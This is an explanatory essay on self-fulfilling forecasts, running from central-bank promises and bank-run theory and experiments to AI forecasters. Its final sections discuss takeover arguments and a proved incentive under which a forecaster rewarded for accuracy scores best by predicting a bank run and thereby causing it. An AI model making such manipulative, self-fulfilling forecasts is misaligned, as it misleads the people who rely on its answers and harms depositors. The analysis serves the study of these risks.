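In July 2012, investors were charging Spain more than 7.5% a year to borrow for ten years, partly because they feared it might leave the euro. On 26 July, Mario Draghi, the president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said in London that the bank would do "whatever it takes" within its mandate to preserve the currency.

He had no detailed plan yet, and when he failed to produce one on 2 August, Spain's borrowing cost went back above 7%. On 6 September the ECB said it would buy a troubled country's bonds with one to three years left to run, without any limit fixed in advance, if the country accepted the conditions of Europe's rescue fund. Spain's ten-year rate had fallen to about 5.3% by the end of the year. No country ever applied, and the ECB has never bought a bond under the scheme.

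A promise can work without anyone carrying it out, because investors' expectations about whether a government will repay its debt can confirm themselves. Suppose a government owes 100 and can afford to pay up to 5 a year in interest. If investors expect repayment, they ask for 3%, which it can pay. If they expect a default, they ask for 7%, which it can't pay once it has renewed all its debt at that rate.

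Now suppose a central bank offers to buy any amount of the debt at a price equivalent to a 4% interest rate. No investor will sell for less than the central bank would pay, so the rate can't rise above 4%. The government can afford that rate, so investors no longer have a reason to fear default. They go back to asking for 3%, and the central bank doesn't have to buy anything. Deposit insurance stops bank runs in the same way.

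In the notation used for the newspaper's forecast of withdrawals, a forecaster chooses ŷ but can't change the response function R, the rule that turns forecasts into outcomes. Someone who credibly promises to trade, and has the resources to do so, changes R itself and can remove the bad fixed point. If Draghi had only predicted that Spanish interest rates would fall, investors who doubted him would have had no reason to change their minds. Because his promise was backed by resources, even an investor who thought Spain's finances were hopeless had to consider that she might soon be selling to a buyer who could create euros.

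The promise also works only if the government can afford to pay the lower interest rate. If the government in the example could afford only 2 a year, it would default even at 3%, and the central bank would end up owning its bad debts. The promise must be large enough too. Since 2010 the ECB had spent roughly €200 billion on the bonds of weak members under an earlier scheme, which it described as temporary and limited. Borrowing costs kept rising again, presumably because investors expected the buying to stop.

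It is still hard to say how much of the fall in rates Draghi caused. European leaders had agreed in June to supervise the euro's banks jointly, and Angela Merkel, the German chancellor, made it known that she supported him. Without her support, investors might have doubted that the ECB would be allowed to keep its word. Still, the timing is good evidence that Draghi had an effect, since Spain's borrowing costs fell while its economy kept shrinking. The ECB got the lower rates it wanted, and investors who had bought Spanish bonds in July made money.

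The ECB had promised to pay in its own currency, which it can create, whereas the Bank of England in 1992 had to pay in marks and dollars. A government defending its currency can promise to spend without limit only if someone else supplies the foreign money.

### Dollars for the peso

Argentina found such a supplier in 2025. President Javier Milei's party lost an important provincial election on 7 September, and investors began to doubt that his programme of spending cuts would last. The government allowed the peso to move only within a band against the dollar, and the central bank spent $1.1 billion in the three days to 19 September to keep the peso from falling below it. The bank had few dollars to spare, and many economists thought the peso was overvalued.

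On 22 September, the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that "all options" for stabilising Argentina were on the table. Bessent had run Soros's London office in 1992, so he had seen, as a speculator, a currency defence that markets only half believed. The peso rose sharply on the day of his announcement. Two days later he said that he was negotiating a $20 billion swap line, which would let Argentina exchange pesos for dollars and reverse the exchange later. In October the Treasury went further and bought pesos in the market.

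The initial relief from these steps wore off within days, and by 24 October, the last trading day before national elections, the peso was back near the weak end of its band. Traders had reason to doubt how long the support would last, because President Trump had said on 14 October that the United States would not be generous with Argentina if Milei lost. The promise would therefore have lapsed after the defeat that traders feared, when Argentina needed it most.

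Milei's party then won about 41% of the vote, far more than most polls had suggested, and Argentine shares and bonds rose sharply. The peso also rose but soon lost part of its gain. In January 2026, Bessent announced that Argentina had repaid all of the roughly $2.5 billion it had drawn on the swap line and that the Treasury no longer held any pesos. He put the American profit at tens of millions of dollars.

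The peg survived and the Treasury made money, so Bessent did better than Soros had in Russia. But it is unclear how much of this was his doing. American money probably kept the peso inside its band until the vote, and Milei might have lost the election if the peso had collapsed in October. Yet traders remained unconvinced before the result was known, despite the $20 billion and the American Treasury's assurances. Investors who held Argentine bonds through October gained far more than the Treasury did, which is why some Democratic senators complained that Bessent had rescued hedge funds at the taxpayer's risk.

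## Whether a signal alone can move a crowd

Draghi could create euros and Bessent had dollars to lend, so even investors who doubted their judgement had reason to take them seriously. Most people who predict a crash can't back their words with that kind of money. Banks are a good place to study the effect of words alone, because depositors can act within hours and economists have worked out in detail when a belief is enough to ruin a bank.

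### A sound bank that can still fail

Merton's bank failed because of a rumour, but he didn't explain why anyone would set up a bank that a rumour could destroy. Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, explained it by treating a bank as a kind of insurance for people who don't know when they will need their savings. The bank invests those savings in projects that pay well if they run to the end, and it promises people who have to withdraw early more than they would have got by ending a project of their own.

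Diamond later gave a simple example in *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (2007). Each of 100 people has 1 to invest. It grows to 2 if they leave it for two years, but is still worth only 1 after one year. After a year, 25 of them will turn out to need their money. Without a bank, those 25 would get 1 each and the other 75 would get 2 each. A bank can pay 1.28 to anyone who withdraws after a year. If only the 25 withdraw, it pays out 32, and the remaining 68 it holds grows to 136, or 1.81 for each person who waited. Cautious people prefer this because those who need their money early get more.

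But the bank now owes up to 128 on demand and has only 100. If 57 people withdraw, those who wait get 1.26, which is less than 1.28. If all 100 try to withdraw, the bank can pay only the first 78. A depositor who doesn't need her money should therefore take it out if she expects 57 or more others to withdraw. The bank's projects carry no risk, and it can end them early without losing any of the original investment. It can fail only because it promised more than 1 to people who withdraw early, and that promise is also the reason the bank is useful.

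Diamond and Dybvig thought almost anything could start such a run, including "a negative government forecast, or even sunspots". People would still use the bank if they thought a run was unlikely enough, but the model provides no way to calculate how likely one is.

In *Demand-Deposit Contracts and the Probability of Bank Runs*, Goldstein and Pauzner made it possible to calculate the probability of a run. They let the bank's projects fail sometimes and gave each depositor a slightly different private estimate of the bank's prospects, much as Morris and Shin had done for currency pegs. A run then happens only if the prospects are below some threshold. This was harder to prove than for a currency peg, because each extra trader who attacks a peg makes attacking more attractive, but the incentive to join a bank run peaks when the bank has just run out of money and then falls as more withdrawals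 spread the same money more thinly.

A simplified version shows where the threshold lies. Suppose that all the depositors can wait and care only about their average payoff, and that the projects pay 2 with probability p and otherwise nothing. The bank pays r to anyone who withdraws early. A depositor at the threshold regards every possible turnout as equally likely, and she is indifferent between withdrawing and waiting when

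p* = (1 + ln r) / (2 × [1 + (r − 1) ln((r − 1)/r)])

The more the bank pays people who leave early, the more easily it fails. If r is 1, the threshold is 0.50. Below that, the projects are worth less than 1 on average, so it makes sense to end them. The threshold rises to 0.62 if r is 1.05 and to 0.72 if r is 1.10.

When r is 1.10, a depositor who was sure that everyone else would stay would withdraw only if p was below 0.55. A run on a bank with p at 0.65 is therefore a panic, because depositors would have stayed if they had trusted the others to stay. But nobody could have started such a panic at a bank with p at 0.75. As with currency pegs, this result depends on depositors having mostly private information, so a prominent public statement might make a second outcome possible again.

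American history doesn't settle which model is closer to the truth. *Do Sunspots Matter?* (Arifovic and Jiang, 2014) cites a study by Calomiris and Mason, who found that the condition of banks and local economies explained the bank failures of 1930 and 1931 well, but not the large increase in failures in early 1933. Panic could have been the cause of that increase, but an essay from the Cato Institute offers another explanation. People expected the incoming president, Franklin Roosevelt, to devalue the dollar, so they withdrew money from banks they thought perfectly sound to turn it into gold. A study of individual banks would miss this cause because the withdrawals were a response to the condition of the currency.

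### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) held the cash of thousands of American start-ups and had invested much of it in long-term bonds when interest rates were low. Rates rose in 2022, and the bonds lost value. By the end of the year, the bank had about $15 billion of losses that it hadn't yet deducted from its capital of about $16 billion. The government insured up to $250,000 per customer, which left roughly 94% of the bank's deposits uninsured. On 8 March 2023, the bank announced that it had lost $1.8 billion by selling bonds and wanted to raise $2.25 billion from investors.

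The next day, customers withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of all deposits. Axios' *Twitter fueled run on Silicon Valley Bank, new paper finds* (2023) called it the largest bank run in history. According to the Federal Reserve's review, the bank expected customers to withdraw another $100 billion on Friday, but regulators closed it that morning.

Several venture capital firms, including Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, had advised the companies they invested in to withdraw their money. The advice could spread fast because the depositors shared investors and knew one another. It was good advice for any single company, whether or not the bank could have survived if they had all stayed. Thiel doesn't seem to have gained from the advice, since he later said $50 million of his own money had been stuck in the bank.

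Tweets by investors, who used Silicon Valley Bank's stock ticker, SIVB, jumped at around 9 a.m. on 9 March. Tweets that used the bank's name took off about two and a half hours later, according to Cookson and Schiller (2023), in *The economists who studied the tweets that predated the SVB bank run*. This is consistent with investors noticing the trouble first and depositors then telling one another to leave.

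In *Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst*, Cookson, Fox and colleagues (2023) compared SVB with other American banks, using about 5.4 million tweets, to find out whether the talk itself did any damage. They measured how much people had tweeted about each bank before the run, so that the run couldn't have caused the tweeting. They used falling share prices as a stand-in for withdrawals because banks don't publish hourly deposit figures. In a June 2023 draft, the most-tweeted-about third of banks lost 6.6 percentage points more of their market value than the others. In a 2025 revision, they estimated that highly exposed banks lost 4.3 points more.

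The revision also changed the explanation. In the 2023 draft, immediate losses followed negative tweets. In the later version, attention amplifies the risk of a run, especially when many people retweet a message, but negative sentiment doesn't. This is how a coordination signal should work, because a depositor who sees that thousands of others have read a message learns something about what they may do, regardless of its content.

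Twitter did the most harm to banks that were already fragile. Unrecorded bond losses alone didn't explain the falls in share prices, but losses combined with uninsured deposits did. Among the banks where this combination was worst, those with the most Twitter activity lost about 30% of their value between 6 and 14 March, while those with little activity lost about 15%. This is closer to Goldstein and Pauzner's account than to a run caused by belief alone.

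The study probably can't separate the effect of Twitter from the effect of the friendships behind it. Customers who tweet at one another a lot presumably also phone and text one another, and those messages leave no public record. Cookson and colleagues found stronger effects when they looked only at tweets from people in the start-up world, which fits either explanation. Many of the tweets also passed on facts about the bank's losses, although the researchers found clear cases of misinformation too.

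On 26 June 2008, Senator Charles Schumer released a letter that questioned whether the Californian bank IndyMac could survive. Depositors began to withdraw their money, and regulators closed the bank on 11 July. Arifovic and Jiang note that people blamed the letter for the panic. But IndyMac had made many bad mortgage loans, so it might have failed later even without the letter.

### How insurance removes the lever

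Diamond and Dybvig looked at two ways to stop a run without proving the rumour false. One is for the bank to announce that it will stop paying after a certain number of withdrawals, which is 25 in Diamond's example. Anyone who waits is then sure of 1.81, so she has no reason to join a run, however many people she expects in the queue. But a bank rarely knows how many customers really need their money. If 35 do, 10 of them can't get it.

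Deposit insurance avoids this problem. The government promises that depositors will get what the bank owes them, and it can raise taxes to pay for this, even from people who have already withdrawn. A private insurer could promise only as much as it held in reserve. Insurance flattens the response function, so whether a newspaper forecasts 25 withdrawals or 100, only the 25 people who need their money will come. If the number who need their money is predictable, the government never has to pay.

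A guarantee protects a bank only against withdrawals of the deposits it covers. On Sunday 12 March 2023, the American authorities guaranteed all deposits at SVB and at Signature Bank, which had also failed. Large depositors elsewhere had to guess whether their deposits would be guaranteed too. Many of those at First Republic, the bank with the second most tweets about a run, withdrew their money, and the bank failed on 1 May.

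Deposit insurance has a drawback, as Diamond and Dybvig acknowledged. A bank can take bigger risks when its customers no longer care what it does with their money, so the government has to supervise it. If the government insured everyone but supervised badly, there would be fewer panics but there might be more banks that deserved to fail.

### Forecasts that everyone knew were random

Researchers can't isolate the effect of a signal in a real bank run, because the people spreading alarm usually know something about the bank. In a laboratory, the experimenter can make a public forecast at random and tell everyone that it is random. If people still follow it, they do so only because they expect others to.

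*Sunspots in the Laboratory* (Duffy and Fisher, 2005) was the first study to show directly that a signal alone can move a crowd. Five buyers and five sellers traded in a market that could settle at either a high or a low price, and before trading they heard a random forecast of one or the other. When traders submitted sealed orders that cleared all at once, the market always followed the forecast. When they could see one another's bids and offers as they came in, it followed the forecast in only four of nine sessions, by the count in *The Power of Sunspots* (Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer, 2012). Forecasts of "sunshine" or "rain" had no effect on traders who had not been trained in what those words might mean.

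Fehr and his co-authors used an even simpler game. Two players each picked a number from 0 to 100 and earned 200 points if they matched on any number, with a penalty that grew with the square of the gap. The 288 students played 80 rounds with changing partners from their own group of six. All six groups that got no signal settled on 50, the safest guess. When both players saw the same random number, either 0 or 100, all six groups learned to pick it, although it didn't affect their pay and nobody had suggested following it.

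Private signals had much less influence. When each player saw her own number and it matched her partner's 62.5% of the time, all six groups went back to 50. When the numbers matched about 90% of the time, they influenced choices in two of the six groups, which theory rules out. How public a signal is seems to matter more than anything else about it, but a signal can work without being perfectly public.

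These students lost nothing by following the signal, because every matching pair of numbers paid the same. Arifovic and Jiang tested random forecasts in a bank-run game, where some outcomes paid much more than others. In each of 50 paid rounds, ten people chose whether to withdraw or wait. Each person earned 2 if everyone waited and 1 if everyone withdrew. Each round began with a random forecast that either many or few would withdraw. In six practice rounds, the experimenters had arranged for the forecasts to come true.

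Waiting paid better only if enough others waited too. When two people out of ten were enough, all six groups ignored the forecasts and waited. When it took nine, all six ended up withdrawing almost every round. When it took seven, four of the six groups followed the forecasts to the end, with about eight people withdrawing after a forecast of many withdrawals and between zero and two after a forecast of few. The other two groups followed the forecasts for 20 rounds or more. Then a few people kept withdrawing after a forecast of few withdrawals, trust broke down, and the groups ran on the bank in nearly every remaining round.

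Random forecasts therefore worked only where people didn't know what to expect from one another. Arifovic and Jiang concluded that officials should choose their words especially carefully during a crisis. A later experiment with far more people gives some reason to doubt their result.

### Ten people and eighty people

In *Ten Isn't Large!* (2020), Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues linked laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia and recruited 1,246 people to play the same game, some in groups of 10 and others in groups of 78 to 90. In standard theory, a group of 10 is already large, so adding people should make no difference.

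| Share who must wait for waiting to pay | Group size | Followed the forecast | Ended in a run | Ended up waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (Arifovic and Jiang) | 10 | 0 of 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 70% (Arifovic and Jiang) | 10 | 4 of 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 90% (Arifovic and Jiang) | 10 | 0 of 6 | 6 | 0 |
| 50% (Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues) | 10 | 0 of 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 50% (Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues) | 78–90 | 0 of 4 | 0 | 4 |
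| 70% (Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues) | 10 | 2 of 12 | 5 | 5 |
| 70% (Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues) | 78–90 | 0 of 8 | 8 | 0 |

No large group settled on following the forecasts. One group of 84 came close, switching between withdrawing and waiting as the forecasts changed until round 39, when too few people went back to waiting. Six of the twelve small groups played under almost the same conditions as in Arifovic and Jiang's experiment, with forecasts that changed equally rarely, and none of the six followed the forecasts to the end either.

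People in large groups didn't start out more nervous, since about the same share withdrew in the first paid round as in small groups. The researchers suggest that it is harder to guess what 80 strangers will do, and that one person's choice has less effect on the total. Luck may also play a part. Suppose each person withdraws with a probability of 40%. In a group of 10, there is a 38% chance that no more than 30% will withdraw, in which case waiting pays and the group may learn to trust it. In a group of 84, that chance is only about 4%.

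A real bank has many more than 84 depositors, so these results count against the idea that a meaningless statement can move a crowd back and forth. They show that it is hard to talk people out of a run, but they don't rule out a statement starting one, because the large groups ran readily in the riskier game. Chakravarty, Fonseca and Kaplan (2012), in *An Experiment on the Causes of Bank Run Contagions*, found a similar imbalance with two banks. Depositors at the second bank could see only how many people had withdrawn from the first. More withdrawals at the first could start a panic at the second, even when the two banks' finances were unconnected, but fewer withdrawals couldn't calm one.

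The experiments also don't test the effect of authority. Participants knew that a computer had picked the forecast at random, whereas depositors who hear a finance minister or a famous investor have to consider that the speaker may know something they don't. This probably makes a real speaker more persuasive than a random forecast, but people are then responding partly to what the speaker may know, rather than to the signal alone.

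In experiments with a large speculator, real money backs the signal. Arikawa, Suzuki-Löffelholz and Taketa (2005), in *A Preliminary Experiment on the Role of A Large Speculator*, tested the prediction of Corsetti and colleagues that a large trader makes small ones attack a currency more readily. The results only partly supported it. After the three economists adjusted the design, the new results, in *Experimental Analysis on the Role of A Large Speculator in Currency Crises* (2005), agreed with the theory. The large trader's arrival and departure had effects of different sizes, which the theory doesn't cover. The support would be more convincing if it had come from the first attempt, although a pilot study is meant to expose faults in a design.

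### Prices that almost confirm a wrong forecast

In the cases so far, people have had to choose between two actions, such as withdrawing or waiting. In markets, people can be wrong by degrees, and a forecast may be close enough to the truth that nobody notices the mistake.

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues tested this in *Price Stability and Volatility in Markets with Positive and Negative Expectations Feedback* (2009). Groups of six forecast a price for 50 rounds and earned more the closer they came. They didn't know that their own average forecast set the price, apart from a small random disturbance, by one of two rules:

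positive feedback: price = 60 + 0.95 × (average forecast − 60)

negative feedback: price = 60 − 0.95 × (average forecast − 60)

The first rule resembles a stock market, where people who expect a higher price buy and so raise it. The second resembles farming, where growers who expect a high price plant more and so lower it. Under both rules, 60 is the only forecast that leads to exactly the predicted price.

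Suppose everyone forecasts 70. With negative feedback, the price is 50.5, and the group can see that its forecast was far off. With positive feedback, the price is 69.5, so the forecast looks nearly right. If everyone then forecasts 69.5, the next price will be about 69, and if they keep copying the last price, the original 10-point gap from 60 will take about 14 rounds to halve. People don't always copy the last price, though. If they see it rising and expect it to keep rising, they can push it further from 60.

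The groups with negative feedback reached a price of 60 within a few rounds. Members of the groups with positive feedback quickly agreed with one another, but on prices that drifted far from 60 for long stretches. *Reflexivity, expectations feedback and almost self-fulfilling equilibria* connects these mistakes with Soros's theory. They make his idea of "fertile fallacies" precise, since the group's belief is false but its forecasts are almost right.

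No one in this experiment tried to lead the others. If a trusted outsider had persuaded a positive-feedback group to expect 70, her influence would probably have faded slowly, judging by the arithmetic, because the group would have had little evidence that she was wrong. In a negative-feedback group, it would probably have disappeared after a round or two.

### False charts, cancelled bets and shocked markets

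Outside the laboratory, a few researchers have planted false signals and watched how long they lasted.

Salganik and Watts (2008), in *Leading the Herd Astray*, built a website where 12,207 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Visitors could see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. Once the ranking had settled, the researchers inverted it for some later visitors, giving the most popular song the download count of the least popular, and so on down the list. From then on, the counts rose with real downloads.

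For most songs, the false popularity became real. But the best songs climbed back over time, so the overall ranking didn't stay inverted. People also downloaded fewer songs, presumably because the charts led them to songs they didn't like. Someone who faked a chart could therefore help many mediocre songs, but would have trouble burying a hit and would reduce total downloads.

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* suggests how a good song can recover. Many people choose whatever is popular, but some pick what they think is best. Their choices make the good song slightly more popular, which gives the next people a reason to pick it too, and it may climb from a small minority to the lead. This requires enough people who judge for themselves. That is easy with a song, because listening takes a few minutes and costs nothing, but a depositor has no such way to test a bank.

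In *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?* (1998), the economist Colin Camerer tried to mislead people betting their own money at American racetracks. He placed bets of $500 or $1,000 on horses and cancelled them before the race, which cost him nothing. The odds at these tracks depend on how much money each horse has attracted, so his bets visibly shortened them. Other people then bet slightly more on these horses than on similar ones he had left alone, but the net effect was close to zero and could have been chance. Camerer suggested that some bettors read information into his bets and others didn't, and that their reactions roughly cancelled out.

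Racetrack betting has built-in negative feedback. Each dollar bet on a horse lowers the payout to everyone else who backs it, so anyone who thinks the crowd has overrated a horse can do better by betting on another. Depositors can't profit in this way by keeping their money in a bank while others withdraw theirs.

False prices can persist in prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, even though contrarians can profit there too by trading against those prices. Rasooly and Rozzi tested this in *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?* (2025). They made random trades to shift the price in 817 markets and recorded the prices hourly. The effects faded somewhat but were still visible after 60 days. Markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders, more trading, or an outside source of estimates, such as a published forecast of the same event.

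A manipulated price that stays wrong for 60 days may have persuaded people, or they may not have bothered to correct it. In a market with few traders, the second explanation seems at least as likely, so the price's persistence is weak evidence that the manipulator changed anyone's mind. The price could still mislead outsiders who read it as the odds of the event. But the event itself would become more likely only if some of those outsiders acted on what they read, which Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment didn't test.

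Corrections take time as well as independent judgement. The best songs needed thousands of later visitors to recover, and the prediction markets had not fully recovered after two months. SVB closed less than two days after its announcement. A customer who thought the alarm was exaggerated could have left her money in, but that alone would not have kept the bank open long enough to show she was right.

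## Whether AI forecasters can steer what they forecast

A customer who hears a rumour about her bank can now ask an AI system how likely the bank is to fail, and thousands of other customers can ask the same system the same question that evening. In the laboratory, random forecasts influenced people only under narrow conditions, but these customers would have good reason to think the system's answer was informative.

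According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), the best models now probably match superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting world events. Hatch, whose firm sells human forecasts, objects in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the human forecasts in that comparison are two years old and were made on different questions. AI forecasters are also much easier to consult. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked one how likely it was that Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It produced an estimate of 7% in five minutes, with 212 sources, for $8. A rival system's estimate was 8.8%, and a human superforecaster's was 5% to 10%.

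### Predicting a society and steering one

Some people who doubt that an AI system could take control of the world argue that nobody, however intelligent, can foresee enough to plan it. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* bases this argument on chaos. Uncertainty at the scale of atoms can grow until it makes large events unpredictable, much as a tiny misreading ruined the forecast of Beinhocker's thermostat. Elsewhere, AI Impacts applies the argument to stories in which an AI system makes one odd remark to its keeper that sets off a long chain of events ending in catastrophe. It argues that "no intelligence in the world" could make the predictions such a plan needs, but adds that this isn't a crux for many people. *Don't Fear the Reaper* also rejects the takeover scenario, on the ground that the scenario depends on a system rapidly improving its own ability to predict its environment.

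The argument from chaos isn't about reflexivity, because atoms don't react to forecasts. The reflexive argument appears more in passing remarks. Communications of the ACM's *Don't Feel Bad If You Can't Predict the Future*, a column from about 2012, holds that powerful machines are "no match for chaotic events and human declarations". A commenter on Astral Codex Ten was more exact, discussing a forecast that colds will become rarer. That outcome depends on people using nasal sprays and refitting their buildings, and they may not bother if they have read that colds will become rarer anyway.

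Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* that AI is a tool people can keep under control. In a passage that Alexander quotes, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because most of the remaining error is "irreducible". They also predict that it won't meaningfully outperform them at persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right about persuasion, that would limit an AI forecaster more than any inability to predict events.

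Their opponents answer that an influential system only has to bring an outcome about, which may take much less foresight than predicting it from outside. A reader of *Superintelligence is not omniscience* on the forum LessWrong compares this to pinball, where an expert can't predict the ball for long but keeps it where she can still control it. The reader adds that "Even an Oracle can act by answering questions", if it picks the answers that lead people to further its intentions. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* argues that sceptics would have to rule out every way of avoiding or altering a chaotic system, and quotes a remark it attributes to the mathematician John von Neumann, "What we cannot predict, we shall control". *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, points out that a weaker player can't predict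 the moves of the chess program Stockfish but can be confident that it will win.

However, Stockfish plays by fixed rules, and a pinball player can correct each shot after seeing the last. Soros coped with uncertainty similarly, by dropping bets that went wrong. The reply is weaker when an actor gets only one attempt, as in a run that has already started, or when people change their responses once they notice what the actor is doing.

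Forecasting skill may matter less to this dispute than it seems. In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander makes rough guesses at how good an AI forecaster could ever become. Suppose a prediction market gives 50% to an event that is going to happen. His guesses imply that the best possible system would, on average, give it between 54% and 62%. He thinks such a gain would be valuable, but it falls far short of foreseeing how a crowd would react to each possible announcement. If the guesses are anywhere near right, an AI forecaster's influence over events would have to come mainly from how many people act on its answers.

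### Measuring how far a system can move people

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a way to measure this hold. Let U be the people who use a firm's system, and f any version of the system that the firm could introduce. Let z(u) be what user u does now, and z_f(u) what she would do under version f. The firm's performative power is

P = max over f of { average over u in U of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))] }

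where dist is the distance between the two behaviours and E averages over chance.

Suppose four people watch 0, 10, 20 and 30 minutes of political videos a day on a platform, and would watch 10, 10, 40 and 30 minutes if it used a different recommendation model. The changes are 10, 0, 20 and 0 minutes, or 7.5 on average. If no other model would produce a larger average change, the platform's performative power over this kind of viewing is 7.5 minutes.

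The formula for performative power measures how far people move, regardless of direction. A platform could have a lot of it and still fail to move its viewers in the direction it wanted, much as large currency traders seem able to disturb exchange rates without profiting.

A firm with little performative power can't do much better than learn from the data it already has. Hardt and colleagues also studied a model in which people change their behaviour to get more favourable predictions. A monopoly can have a great deal of power in this model, because people will go to as much trouble as the service is worth to them. Its power is greatest if it can tailor its decisions to each person. Competition reduces this power, which can fall to zero if two firms offer services that are perfect substitutes.

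Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured the power of search engines in a field experiment. The European Commission had alleged in 2017 that Google steered clicks away from other companies' shopping services and towards its own, but there was no agreed method for testing how much a search engine could do this. More than 80 people installed a browser extension that took about 40 milliseconds to rearrange their search results at random before the page appeared. Over five months, they made about 57,000 everyday searches.

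When the extension moved Google's top result down one place, that result got 42% fewer clicks. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. When a lower position was combined with advertisements or shopping boxes, clicks fell by 66%. The effect on Bing seemed larger, but the participants used Bing too little for a precise estimate. These were small changes, so the figures are a lower bound on what a search engine could do by redesigning its ranking.

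The experiment is strong evidence that people follow a ranking, but a wrong click has almost no consequences, and few people would move their savings so casually. It is therefore weak evidence about what they would do if an AI system forecast that their bank would fail.

Search results also influence each person separately. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that older economic theories dealt with one central forecast of the whole economy, whereas a machine-learning model changes behaviour through predictions about individuals. An AI system that answers private questions is somewhere between the two. A customer who asks about her bank sees only her own answer, but she may guess that others are getting a similar one. In a number-matching game run by Fehr and colleagues, private signals had much less influence than public ones, even when players' private signals usually agreed. So a forecast on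 an AI system's front page is probably more dangerous to a bank than the same forecast given privately to a million people.

### How a reward for accuracy can favour a bank run

In *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019), a short story by the AI safety researcher Abram Demski, the makers of a forecasting machine want only accuracy. But people act on the machine's answers, so it can also become more accurate if its answers make the world more predictable. In a passage quoted in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, the narrator recalls George Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever, and reflects that this would be "a nice reliable outcome which minimizes prediction error".

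The story also describes the opposite danger, in which someone bets on an unlikely event in a prediction market and then profits by making it happen. The real cases in *Real-Life Examples* mostly involve people rather than machines. In July 2017, an unknown pollster called Delphi Analytica published a poll, possibly invented, in which the musician Kid Rock led Michigan senator Debbie Stabenow 30% to 26%. On the betting site PredictIt, a contract on her re-election fell from 78 cents to 63 before ending the day at 70. Kid Rock shared the poll and later said he would take a "hard look" at running.

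A confident forecast can also affect events by influencing a single reader. Days before the 2016 American election, the FBI director James Comey wrote to Congress that he had reopened an investigation into Hillary Clinton's emails. He later acknowledged that he had assumed she would win, and that this was a factor in his decision to send the letter.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) analyzed an AI forecaster's incentives mathematically in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. Under a proper scoring rule, such as squared loss, forecasters cannot expect to improve their score by reporting a probability they don't believe. This guarantee assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event.

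In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI system publishes a probability p that a bank will suffer a run. Because readers react, the true probability becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The forecast is exactly right at 10%, 60% and 90%. Suppose the developers reward the system for low squared loss. The formula then gives these results:

| Forecast of a run | True chance of a run | Average loss |
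|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The system scores best by forecasting that a run is certain, which raises the chance of a run to 95%. If it had published 10% instead, the forecast would have been exactly right and the bank would have had a 90% chance of surviving. But the forecast of certainty has a better expected score under squared loss, because an outcome with a 95% chance is easier to predict than one with a 90% chance.

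Developers train language models with a different rule, the logarithmic score, which gives a forecast of 100% an infinite penalty if the event doesn't happen. This rule hardly helps the bank, because the best forecast is then about 97%, and a run follows about 94% of the time.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule sometimes gives its best score to an inaccurate forecast, even when the world dampens a forecast's effect and only one forecast would be exactly right. If people's responses vary smoothly and somewhat at random, a forecast strictly between 0% and 100% almost never both scores best and matches the resulting probability. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast was typically off by the equivalent of moving about 7 percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. The simulations used simple linear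 responses, so they give only a first idea of how large the problem might be.

Whether a real system would learn to exploit this depends on how its developers train it. Quintin Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* disputes the idea that systems trained to predict will look for ways to make their predictions easier. The objection seems right for a language model trained on existing text or a forecaster trained on past events, because neither can change the data it learns from. The incentive appears when developers train a system on events that happen after it has published its forecasts, or keep whichever version has done best on live questions. The system doesn't have to scheme for this selection to favor self-fulfilling forecasts, since any version that happened to make them would do well.

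### Remedies and what they cost

Changing the scoring rule helps only a little. For yes-or-no events, Oesterheld and colleagues found rules under which the highest-scoring forecast is as close to the truth as one likes. But these rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others. A human expert might earn millions of dollars for precision near 67% and a few cents for precision near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no rule works in general. Even a rule that ensured honesty would favour either the lowest or the highest of the honest forecasts, so in the newspaper's case it might still favour 90%.

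Developers could instead keep retraining the system on the latest results, which doesn't reward it for choosing one honest forecast over another. But as with the forecasts of 54 and 56 withdrawals, the starting forecast determines the final one. A forecast that starts at 50% drifts down to 10%. One that starts at 70% drifts up to 90%, and nobody prevents the run even though nobody aims for it.

Some researchers propose having the system predict a world it can't influence. Its developers might, for instance, seal a random few of its answers so that nobody could act on them, and reward it only for those. The answers would then describe what happens if nobody hears the forecast, which may not be what people need to know. A projection from the summer of 2014 similarly put Ebola cases at up to 1.4 million by early 2015 if the epidemic grew without further intervention. The real number was far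 lower, partly because, according to an account quoted in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, the projection served as a "call to arms". The projection was useful as a warning but not for planning for the actual number of patients.

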